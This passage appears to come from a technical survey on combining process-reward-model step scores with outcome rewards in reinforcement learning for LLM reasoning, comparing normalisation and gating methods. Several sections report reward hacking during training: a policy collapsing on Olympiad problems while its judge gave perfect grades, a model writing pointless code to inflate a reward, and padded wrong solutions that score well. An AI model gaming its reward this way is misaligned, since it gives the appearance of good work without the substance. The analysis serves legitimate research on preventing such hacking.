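Clipped progress rewards pay a policy for falling back and recovering. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prevent this with a "historical watermark", which records the best position a solution has reached so far. They use no PRM. After each step they measure $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to the reference answer. The watermark and the reward are

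$$h_k = \max(h_{k-1}, \ell_k), \qquad g_k = \max(\ell_k - h_{k-1},\ 0),$$

with $h_0 = \ell_0$. Suppose the values of $\ell_k$ are −2.0, −1.5, −1.8, −1.4 and −1.6. The step to −1.5 earns 0.5, and the step to −1.4 earns only 0.1, its gain over the previous high. The other two steps earn nothing. If the algorithm simply discarded negative changes, the recovery from −1.8 to −1.4 would earn 0.4.

The rewards for a whole solution add up to $h_K - h_0$, the highest value it reached minus the value it started from. A detour that sets no new high therefore leaves the total unchanged, however long it is. But mistakes made after the highest value don't reduce the total either. In the example, the last step makes the right answer less likely but leaves the total at 0.6, and a solution that nearly reaches the answer and then moves away from it keeps all its process reward. Wang and colleagues therefore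 don't claim policy invariance. They normalise an exact-match reward separately and give the process term a weight of only 0.01. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about one-time bonuses in general, which can't accumulate but can still change which trajectory the policy favours.

*Tev* (2026), a set of training environments for agents that work on files, bases its potential on programs that check which parts of a task are complete. The potential falls when the agent destroys finished work, and it equals 1 exactly when the final verifier accepts the result. This method is practical when a program can check every intermediate state, which is rarely possible in mathematical reasoning.

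The watermark also gives less step-level credit than its formula suggests. The algorithm adds up the rewards for each solution, normalises the totals across the group and applies the result equally to every token of the reasoning, so a step that sets a new high gets no more credit than the steps around it. Because $\ell_0$ is the same for all solutions to a question, the process term only ranks solutions by the best position each reached.

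Wang and colleagues tested the full method with 3-billion-parameter models on eight datasets, and it beat GRPO with outcome and format rewards on all of them, by 2.2 to 11.0 points on the text datasets and by up to 9.0 points on those with images. Each figure comes from a single run. The method also trains the policy directly on its own correct solutions, and for questions with images it reduces the reward when the policy could predict the answer without the picture, so the gains can't be attributed to the watermark alone.

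## Putting step scores and outcome rewards on one scale

The watermark method gives its process term a weight of 0.01, but that weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of both rewards. Putting them on one scale involves two separate problems, calibration and relative size. Calibration is how closely a score, read as a probability, matches how often the predicted event happens. If a PRM gives many prefixes a score of 0.8, about 80 per cent of them should lead to correct answers. Relative size matters because a PRM produces a continuous score at every step, while exact match produces a single 0 or 1, so the PRM can easily influence the update more than the answer does. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. For example, eight perfectly calibrated scores of 0.9 add up to 7.2, while a correct answer is worth 1.

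### Scores as probabilities

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested how well PRM scores predict success. Six language models wrote solutions to problems from MATH-500 and two years of AIME. The researchers then had each model finish its own partial solutions repeatedly, and took the share of correct answers as the true chance of success.

One of their measures is the expected calibration error. It sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between the mean score and the success rate in each bin, weighting each bin by the number of scores in it. If the prefixes in one bin score 0.8 on average and 55 per cent of their continuations succeed, that bin has a gap of 0.25. The table gives the error of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for three of the models, before and after recalibration.

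| Model writing the solutions | MATH-500: before, after | AIME: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279, 0.094 | 0.236, 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098, 0.086 | 0.355, 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110, 0.086 | 0.508, 0.069 |

Nearly all of the PRM's error came from overestimates, which accounted for 97 per cent of its mean squared error with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME. Park and colleagues report that the overestimates are worse for weaker models and harder problems. Their figures broadly support this on MATH-500, but on AIME the weakest model has the smallest calibration error, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which solves the most problems per attempt, has the largest. Perhaps the PRM scores a weak model's bad steps more accurately than a stronger model's fluent steps that don't lead to a correct answer.

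Part of the gap arises because this PRM learned to find errors rather than predict success. A score near 1 can therefore correctly mark a step as error-free but overestimate the chance that the solution will succeed.

The PRM's input also doesn't identify which model will continue the solution, so its score can't reflect that model's ability. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the error in the score should change during training. Suppose a prefix scores 0.6, and the policy succeeds from it 30 per cent of the time early in training and 80 per cent of the time later. The score is first too high and then too low, so no single correction made before training can fix both errors.

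To recalibrate the PRM, Park and colleagues replaced its output layer and trained the new one on measured success rates from 500 MATH questions. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate instead of one value. For the quantile $\beta$, the loss for a prediction $\hat r$ when the measured rate is $p$ is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\,p-\hat r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\,\hat r-p).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, an overestimate is penalised nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the prediction becomes a cautious lower estimate. Recalibration brought the error on AIME below 0.1 for all six models. Some of these figures make the method look better than it is, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4 per cent of AIME problems per attempt, and a PRM that always predicted a rate near zero would be well calibrated for it. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026)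 uses a PRM of this quantile type in reinforcement learning and centres the scores of incorrect solutions, but it keeps the PRM frozen, so the calibration can't adjust as the policy changes.

Calibration matters when a PRM's scores are used to set a quantity, but not when they only rank solutions, since squaring every score would leave the order unchanged. Park and colleagues used scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, getting at least one correct solution with probability $C$ takes about $\log(1-C)/\log(1-p)$ attempts. For $C = 0.99$, that is 2 attempts at $p = 0.9$ and 21 at $p = 0.2$. With the raw scores, they drew about one sample per MATH-500 problem, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8 per cent. With recalibrated scores, they drew about 41 on average and the model solved 46.2 per cent, close to the 47.6 per cent it solved when they always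 drew 64.

A calibrated value score equals the expected exact-match reward, so during training a difference of 0.1 in the score counts as much as a tenth of a correct answer. Without calibration, a developer can't use this equivalence to choose how much weight to give the scores.

### A judge that training broke

Good calibration at the start of training can disappear completely, as Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *PAPO*. They used a judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the scorer. It reads a reference solution and grades the policy's solution against a rubric: 0 for fatal errors, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 1 for fully correct reasoning. They call the judge a PRM, although it grades whole solutions and not individual steps.

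Three annotators graded 500 MATH-500 solutions from the untrained policy, Qwen2.5-7B, without seeing the judge's grades. Their majority verdict matched the judge's on 91.2 per cent of all solutions and on 94.6 per cent of the 332 with correct answers, so agreement on solutions with wrong answers was about 85 per cent. Among solutions with correct answers, those the judge graded 1 had an average human grade of 0.976, and those it graded 0.5 averaged 0.513.

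The researchers then trained the policy on the judge's grade alone. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0 per cent in the first 300 training steps. After that, the solutions grew much longer and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 per cent within 100 steps, while the judge's average grade rose to 1.0. On one hard number theory problem, all three sampled solutions began with relevant work, moved on to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, and gave the answer to that exercise.

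The judge gave a perfect average grade to a policy that gets almost every Olympiad problem wrong. The change in the policy's own solutions is a more likely cause than problem difficulty, which can hardly explain that grade. Difficulty might still explain some of the judge's later errors, because the agreement test used the easier problems in MATH-500.

### Centring and standardising

Group normalisation changes the size of a score whether or not the score is calibrated. Centring subtracts the group's mean, which removes anything that all the solutions share and keeps the differences between them, so a gap of 0.1 stays 0.1. Standardising also divides by the standard deviation, which gives every group the same spread and discards the original unit.

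Suppose a group contains only the correct solutions A and B from the running example. Exact match gives each a reward of 1, so both rewards are 0 after centring and the outcome signal vanishes. (The standard deviation is also 0, and training code usually adds a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) Suppose we then use each solution's mean step score as its process reward. The means are 0.867 and 0.740, a gap of 0.127. Centring gives +0.063 and −0.063. The standard deviation is also 0.063, so standardising gives +1 and −1. A gap of 0.5 or 0.001 would also become +1 and −1, because the standard deviation of two numbers is always half the distance between them.

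The same gap has a much smaller effect in the full group of four. If each answer's total is its outcome reward plus its mean step score, the standard deviation of the totals is 0.525, mostly because two answers are right and two are wrong. A's advantage is then only 0.24 higher than B's, compared with 2 in the group of two. The gap between A's and B's PRM scores therefore has about eight times the effect when C and D are absent, even though the scores themselves are the same.

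Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, prove a similar result for a reward with a fixed price. They train a model that can crop an image to inspect part of it, and charge $\rho = 0.05$ for each crop that did not help. Take a group in which every answer is correct and no crop helped. If solution $j$ used $n_j$ crops and the group's average is $\bar n$, its advantage is

$$-\frac{n_j-\bar n}{\operatorname{std}(n)} \ \text{ with standardising,} \qquad -\rho\,(n_j-\bar n) \ \text{ with centring.}$$

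Standardising cancels the penalty $\rho$, so raising it tenfold would change nothing in such a group. Peng and colleagues therefore standardise the outcome reward but only centre the penalty. Their full method beat outcome-only GRPO by 6.3 to 9.4 points on three visual search benchmarks, though much of that gain may come from how it decides which crops helped.

Centring suits a reward whose unit means something, such as a price, but PRM scores often lack such a unit. If a PRM gives nearly every solution between 0.95 and 0.99, centring leaves hardly any signal. If developers replace it with one whose scores are more spread out, the updates become stronger for no good reason. Standardising avoids both problems, because adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the result. The drawback is that noise in a group with similar scores gets the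 same weight as a real difference. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation is a possible compromise. With a minimum of 0.15, which Peng and colleagues apply to the outcome reward, A and B would get ±0.42 for their step scores instead of ±1.

### Step scores in the original GRPO

GRPO's developers described a process-supervised variant in 2024. It sums normalised step scores and has no outcome term, so it does not need to combine step scores with outcome rewards.

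In the running example, the 19 step scores have a mean of 0.803 and a standard deviation of 0.224. Normalising turns a score of 0.95 into +0.66, 0.8 into −0.01 and 0.2 into −2.68. Adding up each solution's normalised scores gives the advantage of its first step: +0.86 for A, −1.40 for B, −1.82 for C and +2.36 for D.

With centring, an extra step increases the reward only if it scores above the group's average. This removes some of the incentive to pad, but D's padding scores above average, and each padding step adds 0.66. The start of this padded, wrong solution is therefore still reinforced most strongly. This is consistent with the experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which normalising step scores delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

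Adding a standardised outcome reward of +1 or −1 is not enough to correct this. D's first step would still have an advantage of +1.36, and the first step of the correct solution B would have one of −0.40. *SAF-OPD* (2026) describes the same mismatch in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's token probabilities. The outcome advantage is bounded, but the teacher's signal is unbounded and sensitive to scale, so the method controls the size of that signal before adding it to the outcome advantage.

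### Normalising each reward separately

Developers can also add the raw rewards first and normalise the total. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a component with high variance can then dominate the advantage, whatever weight the developer intended it to have. In the running example, the sums of step scores have a standard deviation of 1.91, almost four times the 0.50 of the outcome rewards. With equal weights, after division by the standard deviation of the totals, D gets +1.74 for its step scores and loses only 0.28 for its wrong answer.

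When process, outcome and format rewards go into one pool, the spread of each affects the influence of the others. Wang and colleagues call this problem channel contamination. To fix it, their method, PASS, standardises the rewards separately, a step they call Advantage Fusion.

*GDPO* (2026) uses the same idea for any set of rewards. Suppose one of two solutions earns nothing and the other earns a point from one reward, so the totals are 0 and 1. If the second solution earns a point from each of two rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. Standardising the totals gives ±0.71 in both cases, with a standard deviation that divides by $G-1$. Standardising each reward before adding gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so the solution that earns both rewards gets a stronger update. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, adding rewards first gives the same advantage to different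 combinations with the same weighted total. GDPO finally normalises over the whole batch to keep the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. *LOTAPO* (2026) applies separate normalisation to agents that search for information over several turns.

Separate normalisation can backfire when the process reward is a PRM score. The table compares three ways of combining the outcome reward with the mean step score.

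| Solution | Final answer | Mean step score | Added, then standardised | Standardised separately, then added | As before, but step scores standardised among correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.867 | +1.11 | +1.94 | +2.00 |
| B | correct | 0.740 | +0.87 | +0.47 | 0.00 |
| C | wrong | 0.667 | −1.18 | −2.38 | −1.00 |
| D | wrong | 0.869 | −0.79 | −0.03 | −1.00 |

With separate normalisation, D's high mean step score almost cancels the penalty for its wrong answer. The mean step scores differ by at most 0.2, but standardising gives them as much influence as the difference between right and wrong answers. Equal influence is a sensible default only if the two signals are about equally reliable.

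Wang and colleagues identify a further problem, resolution mismatch. The PRM scores individual steps, but one logical decision may take several steps, and a single step may contain more than one decision. PASS's remedy, Chunk-by-Value, groups text of similar value into chunks and gives all the text in a chunk the same credit. A simple version of this rule would put B's two doubtful steps in one chunk and D's seven padding steps in another. Credit would then depend less on where the policy puts its line breaks. However, the chunk boundaries come from the process signal itself, so a PRM that scores the steps wrongly will also divide the solution in the wrong places.

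### Comparing quality only among correct answers

PAPO, the method of Tan and colleagues, keeps separate normalisation but compares the judge's grades only among solutions with correct answers. Write $r_i^{\text{out}}$ for the outcome reward of solution $i$, $r_i^{\text{proc}}$ for the judge's grade, and $\mathcal C$ for the set of correct solutions in the group. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i^{\text{out}}-\mu^{\text{out}}}{\sigma^{\text{out}}} + A_i^{\text{proc}}, \qquad
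A_i^{\text{proc}} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{r_i^{\text{proc}}-\mu_{\mathcal C}^{\text{proc}}}{\sigma_{\mathcal C}^{\text{proc}}} & \text{if } i\in\mathcal C \text{ and } |\mathcal C|\ge 2\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations, computed over the whole group for the outcome and over the correct solutions for the grades. A small minimum on each $\sigma$ prevents division by zero. The last column of the table applies this rule to the mean step scores. A high score no longer helps a wrong solution, so D gets the full −1.

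The grades also provide a training signal when every answer in a group is correct. With the outcome reward alone, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's samples with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent during training, as more groups were all correct or all wrong. PAPO kept that share at about 44 per cent.

Multiplying the two rewards, $r^{\text{out}} \times r^{\text{proc}}$, is a simpler way to deny credit to wrong answers. It prevented the collapse, but accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.7 per cent, compared with 46.3 for the outcome reward alone and 51.3 for PAPO. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the single normalisation. In a mixed group, most of the spread in rewards comes from the outcome, so dividing by that spread shrinks the differences among correct solutions. In a group with four wrong answers and four correct ones that the judge grades 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, multiplication gives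 the better correct solutions +1.21 and the flawed one +0.13, a gap of 1.08, while PAPO gives them +1.58 and −0.73, a gap of 2.31.

This explanation is probably incomplete. The paper adds that the product gives little signal when all the answers are correct, but in such a group the product equals the judge's grade, and standardising it gives exactly PAPO's advantages. The researchers also tested a variant that standardises the grades over the whole group, counting wrong answers as 0, and adds the outcome advantage. Its process term is identical to the advantage from multiplication, so it separates good correct solutions from flawed ones by the same amount within any group, yet it reached 49.6 per cent. More than half of PAPO's lead over multiplication therefore seems to come from something other than a larger gap between the advantages of good and flawed correct solutions, such as the additional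 outcome term or variation between runs.

The main comparison averages three training runs per method. Qwen3-4B used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with and without PAPO.

| Base model | OlympiadBench: outcome only, PAPO | Average of six benchmarks: outcome only, PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.3, 38.6 | 32.5, 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3, 51.3 | 41.7, 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3, 59.8 | 47.1, 52.4 |
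| Qwen3-4B | 55.0, 61.1 | 47.8, 53.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.2, 73.4 | 57.5, 61.5 |

PAPO won 28 of the 30 comparisons on individual benchmarks. The OlympiadBench figures for Qwen2.5-7B are each method's peak during training. By the last step, the outcome-only run had fallen to 43.0 per cent, 8.3 points below PAPO.

Two controls show that the content of the grades matters. When Tan and colleagues replaced the grades of correct solutions with random numbers, accuracy peaked lower than in the outcome-only run and ended at 37.4 or 38.5 per cent, depending on how many grades the random scale had. When they rewarded length among correct solutions instead, accuracy rose to 47.0 per cent and then fell to 40.5. A stronger judge with a finer rubric raised PAPO's result from 51.3 to 54.7.

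PAPO is still weak evidence for step-level credit, because every token in a solution gets the same grade. The judge's input also includes a reference solution, which contains information that exact match doesn't use.

Under PAPO, a correct answer can have a negative advantage, as the flawed solution in the group of eight does. The lowest value the researchers observed was about −1.49. In groups of eight, the size used in the main experiments, a correct solution always has a higher advantage than a wrong one, because the process term can't fall far enough to reverse the order. This guarantee doesn't hold for larger groups. In a group of 16 with eight correct answers, seven graded 1 and one graded 0.5, the flawed correct solution gets 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while the wrong ones get −1.

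### Combining the rewards first

In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) instead combine the rewards before computing any advantages. They train agents that use tools, and replace the learned scorer with fixed rules that check, for example, whether quoted evidence appears in the retrieved source, whether an equation is numerically true, or whether code passes the agent's own tests when rerun.

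The weights on these checks add up to at most 1, so the process reward $P$ stays between 0 and 1 however many steps the agent takes. With $E$ as the outcome reward, the total is

$$R = wE + (1-w)P.$$

For the first 50 updates, $w = 1$ and only the outcome counts. After that, training draws a new $w$ between 0 and 1 at random for each question and uses it for the whole group.

A correct solution that passes no checks earns $w$, and a wrong one that passes them all earns $1-w$. The formula therefore guarantees that correct solutions rank above wrong ones only when $w$ is above 0.5, which is true of about half the groups after the first 50 updates. Actual reversals should be less common. With the mean step scores from the running example as $P$, the wrong solution D would outrank the correct solution B only for $w$ below about 0.11.

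When every solution in a group has the same outcome, the weight $w$ has almost no effect. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the shared term $wE$, then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor $1-w$. A process weight of 1 per cent therefore produces nearly the same update as one of 99 per cent. Peng and colleagues proved the same effect for the penalty on a crop. Bounding a reward does not limit its influence once GRPO standardises the total.

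With Qwen3.5-4B, the rule-based checks raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 44.95 to 48.02 per cent, compared with 46.44 when a judge model supplied the process reward. Some of the differences are small. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 3.33 points higher with the rules than with the judge, a difference of one problem out of 30. On HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents, the rules added 2.45 points under GRPO and 2.50 under PPO.

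Another HotpotQA experiment used human-annotated evidence for the process reward. Even with this accurate reward, training on it alone reached 47.27 per cent, barely above the untrained agent's 46.78. Training on the outcome reward alone reached 57.73 per cent, and training on both reached 61.40.

Combining rewards before normalising makes most sense when both are bounded and a developer can say what a unit of each is worth, as with rule-based checks or well-calibrated success probabilities. The chosen relative weight then holds within any mixed group. Combining first also suits PPO, which takes rewards as input and doesn't need a group of solutions to the same question. Separate normalisation suits a learned scorer whose scale is arbitrary, or cases where the process reward has to keep providing a training signal after most answers are right. It is riskier with an unreliable scorer, since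 it can turn a negligible difference in scores into a full-sized advantage.

The published experiments don't show which order works better with the same scorer. Tan and colleagues compared PAPO with a product of the two rewards but not with a weighted sum, and Xu and colleagues did not test separate normalisation.

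## Anchoring step scores to the final answer

PAPO's comparison of grades only among correct solutions is one example of anchoring, which covers any rule that makes the effect of step scores depend on the verified outcome. Anchoring methods differ in what the outcome controls:

- Gating: whether step scores count at all.
- Filtering: which solutions the policy trains on.
- Centring: which average the scores are compared with.
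- Refitting: what the PRM itself learns.

The table applies the first three to the four-solution example, using each solution's mean step score as its process score. The table omits refitting because its effect depends on how the PRM changes during training.

| Rule | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong, padded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gating by solution | +1.15 | +0.84 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
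| Gating by group | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Filtering, two of four kept | +1 | dropped | −1 | dropped |
| Centring among wrong solutions | +1.87 | +1.74 | −1.10 | −0.90 |

None of these rules reinforces D in this group, although centring still prefers it to C.

### Gating by solution

A gate on each solution gives credit for good steps only if the final answer passes the check. *ReCode* (2025), which trains models to write programs, uses a reward model that grades the reasoning between 0 and 1. Its rule, Consistency-Gated GRPO, counts this grade if and only if the program is functionally correct. Wrong programs therefore get no reward for their reasoning, and when every program in a group is correct, training can still use the grades to compare them.

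The gate doesn't stop a model from gaming the other rewards when its answer is correct. *Thyme* (2025) trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to help. All its additional rewards apply only when the answer is correct, and one of them is the share of the model's code that runs successfully. The model responded by writing unnecessary code, such as very simple additions and blocks of only comments.

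Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, apply the gate to step labels. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits each correct solution into steps and labels every step useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion (needless backtracking from correct work) or an error. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} S_u \cdot \prod_k (1-\lambda_k r_k) \cdot \dfrac{1}{1+0.5\ln(N+1)} & \text{if the answer is correct}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

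Here $S_u$ is the share of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share of steps with label $k$ (one of the other four labels), and $N$ is the number of steps. The penalty weights $\lambda_k$ are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant steps, 0.25 for reversions and 0.40 for errors.

A correct solution with six useful steps, three mechanical ones and one redundant one receives a reward of 0.263. Replacing the redundant step with an error lowers the reward only to 0.258, so the formula penalises an error barely more than redundancy. Length has a much larger effect, since ten useful steps receive 0.455 and a single useful step receives 0.743. The policy can therefore raise its reward by leaving out work whenever it can still reach the right answer, and only the gate stops it from leaving out too much.

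Step quality also has little influence in a mixed group. If a share $p$ of the solutions is correct, and their process rewards have mean $\mu$ and variance $\nu$, the variance of the gated reward is

$$p\,\nu + p(1-p)\,\mu^2.$$

The first term comes from differences in quality among correct solutions, and the second from the difference between right and wrong answers. The first term accounts for only about 1 per cent of the total in the running example, but for all of it when every answer is correct.

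A solution-level gate gives no signal until the policy finds correct answers, so SCOPE-RL trains in two stages. The first stage puts a chain of sub-questions before each problem that the policy solves in fewer than half of eight attempts. Another model writes the sub-questions in advance, and the policy never receives their answers. Half of the reward depends on how many sub-questions the policy gets right before its first mistake. The other half requires every sub-answer and the main answer to be correct. With four sub-questions, getting the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25. The second stage returns to the original problems and uses the gated reward.

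The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks and average solution length for Qwen3-8B.

| Training problems | Outcome reward only | After sub-questions | After the gated stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | 55.8%, 6,936 tokens | 65.9%, 6,948 tokens | 66.4%, 5,815 tokens |
| Big-Math | 53.6%, 8,228 tokens | 62.4%, 6,245 tokens | 64.8%, 5,994 tokens |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the sub-questions, which add verified outcomes and involve no step scores. The gated stage added 0.5 and 2.4 points, and its clearer benefit was shorter solutions on DAPO-Math. Three experts compared 200 pairs of correct solutions and preferred SCOPE-RL's to the outcome-only model's in about 70 per cent of cases, but that comparison covers both stages together.

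The gated stage may also have narrowed the range of solutions. On one half of AIME 2025, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 93 to 80 per cent, a difference of two problems out of 15.

One ablation does support step labels. It used the same gate but gave each solution a single grade instead of grading each step. Average accuracy on DAPO-Math was 64.0 per cent, below the 65.9 per cent reached before the gated stage began, and solutions averaged 7,277 tokens.

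### Gating by group

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) applies the opposite condition. It uses the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. It does not use the PRM when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and it makes no reward-driven update when every answer is right.

For an all-wrong group, the method first adds up the PRM scores from each step to the end of the solution. With $v_{i,k}$ as the score of step $k$ in solution $i$, and $K_i$ as the number of steps, it computes

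$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{K_i} v_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover every step of every solution in the group. These sums bring back the incentive to pad. Suppose a group contains only C and D. The sums for C are 2.0, 1.1 and 0.2, while those for D start at 6.95 and fall to 0.3. D's first step gets an advantage of +1.82, and its first five padding steps all get positive advantages. C's two good steps get −0.42 and −0.83.

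Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every sum in a group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive factor, leaves the advantages unchanged. They present this as protection against a policy that learns a style the PRM overrates. But if a style adds 0.05 to the score of every step, it adds 0.05 to the sum at the last step and 0.50 to the sum over the last ten steps. The sums then rise by different amounts, so the proof doesn't apply.

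In practice, the gate limits much of the damage. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH and tested it on six benchmarks. The table shows the average results for their step-level method and for a simpler reward, the product of all the step scores.

| Process reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Sums of later step scores | 21.7 | 27.8 |

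Adding the gate helped much more than choosing the better process reward, which added only 1.1 points once the gate was in place. Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8 per cent. Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO and uses no PRM, averaged 26.6, so the evidence that the PRM adds anything is modest.

The paper's headline gains of about 20 and 12 per cent for its two model sizes are averages of relative improvements. The average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. One improvement, listed as 49.93 per cent, is a rise from 6.67 to 10.00 per cent on AIME, or one more problem solved out of 30.

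### Filtering

With filtering, the PRM affects which solutions enter an update but not the size or sign of their advantages. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, the Process Consistency Filter (PROF). The policy writes eight solutions to each problem and trains on four. PROF ranks correct and incorrect solutions separately by their mean step score. It keeps the correct solutions with the highest means and the incorrect ones with the lowest, so the PRM and the answer check agree as closely as possible on the solutions kept.

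PROF chooses how many right and wrong answers to drop so that the numbers left are as equal as possible. If seven solutions are right and one is wrong, it drops four right ones and keeps the wrong one. In the running example, if PROF keeps two of the four solutions, it keeps A and C. It drops B because its middle steps are doubtful, and D because its mean is too high for a wrong answer. Training therefore neither penalises nor rewards D's padding.

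PROF also subtracts 10 from the mean step score of any solution with only one step or at least 30 steps. Correct solutions of these lengths fall to the bottom of their ranking and are likely to be dropped, while incorrect ones are more likely to be kept so that training can penalise them.

Ye and colleagues compared PROF with GRPO and with a blend that adds 0.8 times the mean step score to the outcome reward. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

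| Base model | Outcome only | Blend | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 23.9 |

In the 7B run, the blend made solutions longer and more repetitive, and the policy's outputs became far less varied. PROF avoided both problems with the same PRM.

PROF samples twice as many solutions per problem as the GRPO baseline. That alone doesn't explain its advantage, because choosing at random from the correct and incorrect solutions did only slightly better than GRPO. Using the PRM to filter only the correct solutions worked about as well as filtering both groups on the Qwen models, and better on Llama, where accuracy reached 25.4 per cent. Filtering only the incorrect solutions lowered Llama's accuracy to 22.7 per cent. The PRM was trained on text in the style of Qwen models, so its scores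 for Llama's incorrect solutions may have been less reliable.

A PRM can still be over-optimised through selection. Accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of sampled solutions increased from 4 to 16, with only four kept each time. This resembles the best-of-$n$ curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

It's also unclear how well the filter detects bad reasoning. Ye and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine the correct solutions that PROF removed, and it found flawed reasoning in 30.1 per cent and none in the rest. Without the same figure for the solutions that PROF kept, we can't tell whether the filter removes flawed solutions more often than sound ones.

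### Centring among wrong answers

PROGRS, which uses the frozen quantile PRM mentioned in the previous section, keeps step scores for wrong solutions but removes their average. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) describe it in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. With $S_i$ as the process score of solution $i$ and $\mathcal I$ as the set of incorrect solutions in its group,

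$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda \tilde S_i, \qquad \tilde S_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ S_i - \operatorname{mean}_{j\in\mathcal I}(S_j) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With mean step scores, C and D average 0.768, so C gets −0.10 and D gets +0.10. D, the padded wrong answer, still scores higher than C. Centring removes the reward the PRM gives to wrong solutions as a group but keeps its ranking of them, including any mistakes in that ranking.

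The full method would increase D's lead. It averages step scores over windows of three and lowers the score of any window whose step scores vary. D's padding steps each score 0.95, so only its last window is lowered. C has only one window, which is lowered because its step scores fall from 0.9 to 0.2. The process scores become 0.42 for C and 0.76 for D, and the centred values become −0.17 and +0.17.

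Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update. Their argument relies on the fact that the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over all solutions. That isn't true over wrong solutions only, where

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is wrong}]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, P(\text{wrong}).$$

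Subtracting a positive average from wrong solutions therefore pushes the policy to give fewer wrong answers. This useful bias is a better explanation than lower noise for why centring works.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with eight solutions per problem. The full method averaged 35.6 per cent accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 30.7 for an outcome-only method with the same number of solutions. Average accuracy fell by similar amounts without centring (to 32.2) and without the penalty for varying scores (to 32.5). On MATH-500, removing centring lowered accuracy from 74.9 to 67.8 per cent, slightly below the outcome-only result of 68.4.

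The advantage was less clear with a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS did better than one of the outcome-only baselines on the three larger benchmarks but worse on the three small competition sets, and averaged 42.1 per cent against the baseline's 42.6.

Centring also doesn't guarantee that wrong solutions have negative advantages. If only one of eight solutions is correct, each wrong one has an outcome advantage of −0.38. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong solution whose process score is more than 0.38 above the average for wrong solutions would get a positive total advantage.

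### Refitting the PRM to outcomes

A gate or filter limits the effect of a PRM's errors without fixing them. Refitting the PRM during training is meant to correct them. If the policy learns to produce padded wrong solutions, the answer check marks them as wrong, and the PRM can learn to score them lower.

The main obstacle is that answer checks don't provide step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids this by defining the outcome reward as a ratio between two language models. With $\pi_\phi$ as the model being trained as a scorer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a reference model and $y$ as a solution, the reward is

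$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

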